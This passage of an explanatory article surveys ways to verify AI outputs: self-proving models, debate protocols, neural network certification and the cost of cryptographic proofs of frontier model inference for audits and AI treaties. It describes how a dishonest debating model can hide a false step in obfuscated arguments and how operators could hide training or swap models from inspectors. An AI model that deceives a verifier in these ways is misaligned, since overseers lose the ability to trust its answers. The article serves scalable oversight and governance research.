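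Checking time depends on the length of the proof, which can be enormous even for a simple claim. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Their computer-generated proof took up nearly 200 terabytes. Most theorems have much shorter proofs, but results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing imply that no computable formula based on a theorem's length can give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

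As in recursion, a SNARK could certify that the proof checker accepted such a proof, so the reader would not have to go through it. The proving overhead would then apply to the checker's work instead of the model's, which could save a lot of computation if a big model found a short proof after a long search.

As with FlashProve's Lean statements, somebody has to confirm that the formal claim is the intended one. If a customer asks for a sorting program and the claim is only that the output is in order, a program that deletes everything satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. The claim must also state that the output contains the same items as the input. Appel and colleagues' 1,865 lines of definitions suggest that checking a claim can take a lot of reading, even for a property as basic as memory safety.

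### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to supply the certificate along with the answer. A person must first design a verifier for one kind of question and prove it sound. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces this verifier with probability at least β on a question drawn at random from a given distribution. If the verifier's soundness error is *s*, the model's answer to such a question is correct with probability at least β − *s*.

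The model may do badly on some questions, because β is an average. The verifier's protection against wrong answers applies to every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, using a transformer with 6.3 million parameters and the same kind of two-number certificate as in the 240 and 46 example. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero. It does a few multiplications and divisions, while the model needs about 12.6 million operations per token.

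| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated its own proofs and learned from those that the verifier accepted. After training on accepted proofs alone, the model got the answer right but failed to prove it for 38.5% of the pairs. A customer who insists on proofs would have to discard those correct answers. With intermediate steps, that share falls to 2.6%. The intermediate steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers.

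Amit and colleagues also prove that training on a number of accepted proofs proportional to *C*²/ε² is enough to produce, on average, a model that proves all but a fraction ε of its answers, where *C* is the maximum number of tokens in the model's part of the proof. Doubling *C* therefore quadruples the number of examples that is enough. The theorem assumes that some weights of limited size do even better than this target, and that the model's outputs change smoothly with the weights. It also assumes that the chance of reproducing an accepted proof is a concave function of the weights, so training can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

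Real neural networks don't satisfy this last assumption, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that theorists often study the simpler case first to build intuition, and their experiment also worked without the assumption. Customers would suffer little harm if it failed, because the theorem concerns only how well the model learns to prove. A badly trained model fails to convince the verifier, but the verifier still won't accept a wrong answer.

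The method's limited scope is a more serious problem. It requires a precise definition of a right answer and a verifier that does less work than solving the problem. So far, each kind of question also needs its own trained model.

### Questions that call for human judgement

Nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair or a medical study has a serious flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts an answer to such a question as correct if a long procedure that includes many small human judgements would produce it. Sum-checks and similar proofs can't certify this procedure, because they need every step written as an equation and human judgement is a black box.

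Their solution is to have two models compete. Model A writes out all *T* steps of the procedure, including its predictions of the human judgements. Model B either accepts the result or points to one step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. Verde's referee similarly settles a dispute between two providers by recomputing a single operation. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest model needs little more work than carrying out the procedure, while the verifier needs much less.

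Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose A leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Because raters disagree, small errors in A's estimates could add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of judgements the verifier needs grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on *T*. The saving disappears once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*, and for some procedures *K* can be as large as *T*.

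The number of ratings can be very large even when it doesn't grow with the computation. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and theorists rarely try to make such numbers small, so a practical system might need far fewer. The protocol also guarantees the right verdict only with probability 3/5. Reducing the error to 1% would require repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict.

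The theorem also assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately, that a person with unlimited patience could check A's whole argument, and that one of the two models argues honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on one model arguing honestly, or on the two being equally capable.

### Arguments that neither side can check

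The best-known objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments. In earlier designs, A split a question into smaller ones instead of writing out the whole argument, B picked one to dispute, and they repeated this until a person could judge what was left. If A is dishonest, it can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither model can find the false one, even if both can infer that there must be one. This problem appeared in experiments with people as well as in theory.

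Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making A write out everything in advance, which takes a lot of work. For a large change to a program, A would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep the splitting. B only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false part. A then has to pick a part where B's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If A has hidden an error so well that A can't find it either, B can give low probabilities to many parts, and A can't show that any of those estimates is unreasonable. B needs only somewhat more computing power than A.

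An honest A can lose in the same way if its argument depends on the exact probability of every part. The guarantee for honest arguments therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities must not change the conclusion much. If A has no stable argument, the protocol rejects a true claim, but it doesn't accept a false one on average. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors.

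Chen and colleagues remove the second model for some procedures. No single-model method can work for every procedure, because the result may depend on each of many unpredictable judgements, and the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same if a small share ε of the judgements is wrong. The model fixes its list of questions and answers at the start. An interactive proof then shows that the conclusion follows from a list very close to this one, and people answer a small selection of the questions again.

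The table compares how the verifier's work grows, where *l* is the length of one question to a person and *n* is the length of the input. The last two rows omit logarithmic factors, and their methods protect only against cheaters with limited computing power.

| Method | What the procedure must satisfy | Checking time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | people always agree | *l* log *T* | constant |
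| Debate | sensitivity of at most *K* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |
| One model | a share ε of wrong judgements changes nothing | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε |
| One model | a low-degree polynomial gives every judgement | *n* | 1 |

Human judgement hardly fits the last row. A database does fit, because a multilinear extension turns any table into such a polynomial. However, the verifier then needs a trusted party to compute one value of that extension.

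Chen and colleagues argue that tolerance for some wrong judgements is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on one mistake has little value. This is reasonable for many questions, and a procedure can ask several people and take the majority answer. It doesn't suit the contract that both groups use as an example. A contract is sound only if every passage is, so one bad passage among a thousand changes the verdict. With a single model, ε would have to be below one in a thousand, and the verifier would have to look at about as many passages as the contract contains, whereas in a debate B only has to point to the bad passage.

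### Certificates for every possible input

The proofs for packet filters cover every packet that could arrive. A similar proof for a neural network is harder to produce because, although the network's program is short and simple, its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and training does not select for weights that are easy to reason about.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 how hard this can get. They studied networks with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Deciding whether such a network has an input, within given ranges, that leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. One can see why it is so hard by building a network out of a 3-SAT puzzle, whose yes-or-no variables become inputs between 0 and 1:

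- For the condition "*a* or *b* or *c*", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*). This is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "not *a*", it uses 1 − *a*.
- For each input *x*, it also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1.

An output is forbidden if every result of the first kind is 1 and every result of the second kind is 0. The network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for checking this would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

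A single input that triggers a bad output proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check this by running the network once. A certificate that a network is safe has to show that no input triggers a bad output. Most computer scientists doubt that every false claim in NP has a short proof that it is false. If they are right, some safe networks have no short certificate.

Practical tools work by bound propagation and branching. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for an input *x* between −1 and 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation tracks the range of possible values through the network. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem at *x* = 0. For positive *x* the second ReLU is zero, and for negative *x* the first is zero, so the sum is at most 1 in both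 cases. The certificate consists of this split and the two bounds. In larger networks, the certificate can include, for each case, a list of multipliers that combine the network's constraints into a contradiction, so a simple checker can confirm the case with ordinary arithmetic.

In the worst case, the number of cases to check doubles with every ReLU that can be either on or off. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds settle most of these without checking each one separately. The tools work best when the claim covers only a small region of inputs, because most ReLUs then stay on or stay off throughout the region. Since 2022 the field's annual competition has included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the claims there cover only small changes to one picture,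 not how the network treats other pictures.

Rounding can also make a certificate wrong. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that tools based on exact arithmetic can certify a network as safe even when the floating-point version fails on some input.

Certifying that a chatbot behaves well on every input would also require a formula for good behaviour, and the inputs vary far more than small changes to a picture do. With the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-32B, there are about 7 × 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts.

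### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Understanding how a network works may let researchers prove something about it without checking every case. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The team trained small transformers from 151 random starting points to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough for a program to try them all and find the exact accuracy.

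They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that reads the weights and computes a lower limit on the accuracy, and an argument that this limit is valid for any weights. They measure the length of the proof by the program's running time. If the transformer finds the largest number by attending most to it, for example, a program can examine small groups of tokens instead of whole sequences. There are only 262,144 ordered groups of three tokens, 1/64 of the number of sequences.

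Shorter proofs generally gave lower, less informative limits, though the limits were better when the explanation was more faithful to the model. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. These leftovers are small and look like noise, so in practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer at once. These worst-case errors also compound as they pass through the network, which would make the problem worse in a model with many layers.

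In later work, Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

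## Could the outputs of frontier models be audited this way?

A certificate for one reply is affordable today. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg uses, FlashProve's proof of a single 1,024-token request costs about four cents, or two thirds of a cent per request in a batch of 24. But a large service answers billions of requests a day, so at these rates proving every reply would cost millions of dollars a day.

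### Proving everything a marketplace handles

Suppose OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, the figure Miller gives, all came in requests of 1,024 tokens to models that take as much work to prove as Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve couldn't actually do this, because many real prompts are far longer than it accepts, but its rates give an idea of the scale:

1. The service handles about 289 million tokens per second. One H100 proves 110 per second, so proving everything takes about 2.6 million H100s.
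2. The service answers 24.4 billion requests a day. At 18.78 MB each, the certificates come to about 460 petabytes a day, while the text itself takes up about 0.1 petabytes.
3. Checking a certificate takes 21 seconds on one processor core, so about 6 million cores would be busy around the clock.
4. One commitment to the weights covers about 16 million requests. The service needs about 1,500 commitments a day at 39 minutes each, which keeps only about 41 GPUs busy.

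Proving would take 160 times as many GPUs as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They would cost about $158 million a day, or $6.30 per million tokens.

Proving one request in a thousand takes about 2,600 H100s and 6,000 cores, and produces 460 terabytes of certificates a day. The GPUs cost about $160,000 a day. An auditor who only wants to catch regular cheating needs much less. Reliably catching a provider that cheats on 1% of requests takes proofs of 459 randomly chosen requests, which one H100 can produce in 71 minutes for about three dollars. About 50 H100s could do this daily for a thousand providers. Catching a provider that cheats on one request in 10,000 would take a hundred times as many proofs.

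The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | H100s to prove everything | H100s to prove one request in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve's published rate | 2.6 million | 2,600 |
| One request at a time, the only mode with a formal proof of zero knowledge | 16 million | 16,000 |
| Model with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion | 0.4 million | 400 |
| Model with 170 billion active parameters out of 4 trillion | 26 million | 26,000 |
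| Texts of 100,000 tokens | 20 million | 20,000 |
| Prover ten times cheaper | 0.26 million | 260 |

The two rows for other model sizes use the earlier fit to FlashProve's times. The row for long texts assumes that FlashProve's work per token would grow with length as Sable's does.

Longer texts make proving harder but reduce the number of certificates. Attestable's prover reaches 53 tokens per second on 16,000-token texts. At that speed, the service would need about 5.5 million H100s, but the certificates would total at most 13 petabytes a day, and only about 18,000 checks would be running at any moment. Most of the 460 petabytes and 6 million cores are therefore due to FlashProve's design and its short texts. noze cautions that, as of August, Attestable had released nothing that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks.

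### Recomputation and secure hardware on the same load

FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as a prefill. An auditor with the weights could instead rerun all 25 trillion tokens on about 36,500 H100s, or one request in a thousand on 37. The fingerprints designed by Ong and colleagues would add about 200 terabytes of data a day, while a shared random seed would add almost none.

The cost of attestation depends on the size of the original fleet. The service would need 36,500 H100s if every token belonged to a prompt, and perhaps 110,000 to 180,000 if the models generated every token. Attestation requires a protected mode, which slowed servers with eight newer GPUs by 3% to 14%. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need 3,000 to 16,000 more GPUs. Sampling doesn't reduce this number, because the protected mode slows down every request on a machine.

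| Method | Extra GPUs for every request | Extra GPUs for one request in 1,000 | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 2.6 million | 2,600 | the fingerprint of the weights |
| Rerun by prefill | 36,500 | 37 | the weights and comparable hardware |
| Attestation | 3,000–16,000 | 3,000–16,000 | trust in the chip makers and in whoever controls the building |

Proofs are worth the extra computation only when the weights must stay secret and the auditor doesn't trust the hardware or the people who run it.

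Opinions differ on how soon secure hardware could cover frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI systems in use, rates attested inference as "near-term". It argues that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting secure hardware that cloud providers already offer. The summary in *AViD Workshop 2026* says current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Such models may have to run across several servers, so tests on a single server don't settle the question.

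### Feasible in the limit, unaffordable for all traffic

For texts of a fixed length, the overhead should stay near 70 to 95 even for a model a thousand times larger, because proving and running both grow with the active parameters. In complexity theory this counts as a success, because no model is too large to certify. But a provider that wanted to prove everything would have to buy 72 GPUs for every one that does prefill, and that ratio doesn't improve as the service grows.

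The overhead also varies with the length of the text. Attention begins to dominate Sable's proving time at about a seventh of the text length at which it begins to dominate the model's own work, so the overhead should rise with length until it levels off at about seven times its value for very short texts. Sable's overhead would then rise from 41–50 to perhaps 200 or 300.

The overhead has fallen quickly. In February 2026, Pal and colleagues described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and in November FlashProve was 72 to 94 times slower. The drop was more gradual than those dates suggest, because Pal and colleagues based their statement on zkLLM, which dates from 2024. A steadier measure is the number of model operations certified per second, which rose about 50-fold from zkLLM to FlashProve in roughly two and a half years, or tenfold every 18 months. Some of that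 gain came from newer GPUs. If the trend continued, proofs would be only about 7 times slower than ordinary inference in 2028, but proving all of OpenRouter's traffic would still take about 260,000 H100s.

Larger batches can't raise throughput another tenfold. Each batch has roughly 51 seconds of shared work, plus 7 seconds for each request. Even if the shared work were spread over an unlimited number of requests, the 7 seconds per request would limit an H100 to about 146 tokens per second, only a third more than today. The work on each request therefore has to shrink, which requires fewer committed values per token, hardware that speeds up all the prover's main operations together, or the use of integer models in everyday service.

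### Which model answered

A certificate shows whether an output came from the advertised model, if the customer knows which fingerprint belongs to that model. Constantin names customers of routing services among those who would benefit. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, points out that a company could also secretly use a more expensive model than the advertised one to get better test results, and that a proof would expose this too.

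Other people may also want to check such a claim, for example when a software developer says that a leading model searched a library for security flaws and found none. In an example from Anthropic, reported by 凤凰网, the provider proves that a specific model spent at least a million tokens examining a particular patch without finding a flaw. Generating the proof at FlashProve's rate would take about 2.5 GPU-hours and cost $6.30, though the model would have to work in pieces of 1,024 tokens.

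Readers should be cautious with such a proof, because the developer may have run the search five times and not disclosed the run that found a flaw. The prompt may also have been poor, so readers need to see it. One remedy for selective reporting is for the developer to register the prompt and random seed in advance, and for readers to treat a missing result as a failure.

### Which model the evaluators tested

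An evaluator could test a model for dangerous abilities and publish the model's fingerprint with the results. If the provider later proves that its replies came from a model with the same fingerprint, users know they are getting the weights the evaluator tested. The evaluator also needs certificates during the test, because otherwise the provider could answer with a more cautious model. Certificates for 10,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would cost about $65.

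The fingerprint covers the weights, but a deployed system also includes standing instructions, filters that block certain requests, and tools the model can use. A provider could switch off a filter and still produce valid certificates. To rule this out, the evaluator's report would have to list these parts and the certified claim would have to cover them. With FlashProve, the evaluator also has to test the integer model, because the certificates apply to that model.

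Developers have their own reason to want this check, since an intruder or a dishonest employee could replace the weights on a server. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites this incentive and notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. However, a developer already has the weights, so it could rerun a sample of replies on separate, well-guarded machines with a small fraction of the computation a proof would take. A proof helps mainly when the developer also has to convince somebody outside the company.

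### Is the hardware doing only inference?

The most ambitious use is in agreements to slow AI development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether international AI agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can verify compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many kinds of claims that might need verifying, including claims about a training run's properties, safety test results and a developer's computing power.

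An agreement could stop the training of stronger models but let existing ones keep running. Inspectors would then need evidence that monitored hardware runs only permitted models, which Lui (2026) calls inference-only verification in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference* presents proofs of inference as part of a toolkit for checking compliance with such rules.

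A proof that some inference happened doesn't show that nothing else ran. If the operator of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs proves only as much inference as 1,000 of them could do, the other 9,000 might be training a new model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking that declared work is correct from checking that the declaration is complete, and treats undeclared computers as a third problem.

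Inspectors could try to close the gap by adding up the proven work and comparing it with the chips' total capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this approach, called compute accounting, as a way to support claims that certain operations did not take place. It works badly for language models, because inference leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. In the vLLM test that served as FlashProve's baseline, each H100 did about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, around 14% of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic. Proofs of all that work would leave the other 86% unaccounted for, and generating text token by token uses an even smaller share.

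A FlashProve certificate also doesn't show when or where the original run took place. The prover recomputes the run later from a record, so an operator could make all the proofs on a small cluster while a large one trained a model. If the operator proved every request, most of the data centre's GPUs would be making proofs, and inspectors would have to confirm that those GPUs weren't training a model either. If the operator proved one request in a thousand, the proving cluster would be about 7% as large as the one needed for prefill.

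Inspectors therefore need physical evidence as well. They could record all traffic in and out of a cluster and demand proofs for random parts of the recording. The proposal for proving frontier training runs also relies on recorders of this kind. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's work splits into small independent pieces, which is true of inference but not of frontier training. Each reply depends only on fixed weights and a fairly short text, so a small separate computation can reproduce it, whereas a newly trained model depends on everything the run has processed. With this check, an inspector could rule out frontier training without seeing any confidential data.

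None of this reveals computers that a country has hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls, and says that an agreement also needs clear rules and an institution to enforce them. Those rules don't exist yet. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

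### Proofs, recomputation or secure hardware for a treaty?

David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical verification tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would later allow the data centres to restart, so having the tools nearly ready would make a treaty less costly and more likely.

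Some researchers think auditors can check frontier models' outputs by recomputing them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* at first called it an open question whether governments could add checks on inference to existing data centres at short notice. A later note in the same article says that recomputing outputs, combined with proofs of what a machine's memory contains, is probably workable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says inspectors would have to look at individual pieces of work, because overall figures, such as the share of computing power spent on training, probably wouldn't be enough to detect secret development.

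Recomputation is difficult because somebody has to run secret weights and private prompts on a machine that both sides accept. A rival country's inspectors can't take the weights home, so recomputation needs a sealed room that lets no data out. Cankaya, who works on verification designs of this kind, now admits underestimating how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be practical, and expects them to remove much of the burden of securing such a room. High proof overhead matters less here because inspectors need only a small random sample.

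Secure hardware needs neither a sealed room nor a second run, but each side must trust the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies auditing the hardware as the biggest problem. In a treaty, the operator may be a government with its own chip laboratories, and the makers of current secure hardware don't claim it can stop such an opponent. Sampled proofs look best for use between rival states once provers can handle frontier models and long texts, but recomputation is better wherever a trusted inspector can work inside the company.

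Lui warns against putting all or most of the effort into inference-only verification. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is technically harder but would let some training continue. An agreement that relied on inference-only verification would have to ban all training on monitored hardware, and many governments that would accept limits on training might reject a ban. Reinforcement learning also generates much of its training text by running a model, so permitted inference in one data centre could produce text for forbidden training in another.

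### Proof after the reply

With FlashProve, a customer can finish checking a reply about 75 seconds after the provider starts on a proof for that request alone, or about four minutes after it starts on a batch. The wait would be longer if the proving hardware were busy. Even a delay of several days does little harm in an audit for substituted models or an agreement between countries, but a few minutes can be too long for an AI agent that sends payments or changes software. The practical answer is to delay only the agent's important actions until the certificate arrives.

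Random audits also require the provider to keep its records for a while. Storage would be manageable, since all of OpenRouter's text comes to about 100 terabytes a day, but some customers pay for a promise that the provider deletes their data immediately. A provider could draw the audit sample within minutes and delete the rest, or customers could keep the records themselves and hand them over when an auditor asks.

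### Who looks after the fingerprints?

After a registrar confirms that a fingerprint belongs to the right model, somebody still has to guard the fingerprint. If an attacker replaced the published fingerprint, certificates for the attacker's model would pass every check. A provider could also give one customer a different fingerprint from the one everyone else receives. A public log like Tinfoil's would make both kinds of fraud visible.

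Frequent model updates make such audits harder, and each new version may need a new safety evaluation. Large services would also quickly reach FlashProve's limit of 16 million requests and need a new commitment. Somebody must confirm that each new commitment contains the same weights as the last, because otherwise a provider could switch models when it renews the commitment.

### Why would a provider take part?

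Providers don't currently have to issue certificates, and Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. An auditor can't produce a proof without the provider's cooperation, and the providers most likely to cheat have the least reason to cooperate.

凤凰网 quotes a sceptical reader who asked who would pay such a high price. For ordinary chat, probably nobody would. Proving every response would add about $6.30 per million tokens to the customer's bill, even for a model with only 17 billion active parameters. This objection is much weaker for audits of a few hundred requests, which cost a few dollars, and for important single answers, such as a legal opinion or a security review, where four cents is a trivial expense. 凤凰网 also expects business customers who care about reliability and audits to prefer providers that offer proofs. A marketplace could create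 demand by requiring random audits of every company it lists, since customers can't easily tell an honest reseller from a dishonest one.

Regulators could require certificates by law. Razzaq lists enforcing a rule that providers serve only approved models as one of four uses that Anthropic sees for FlashProve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. An evaluator with an employee's access could rerun replies inside the company, so domestic law might achieve most of what proofs offer without cryptography. Customers would still need proofs, and so would foreign governments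 that no company would let in.
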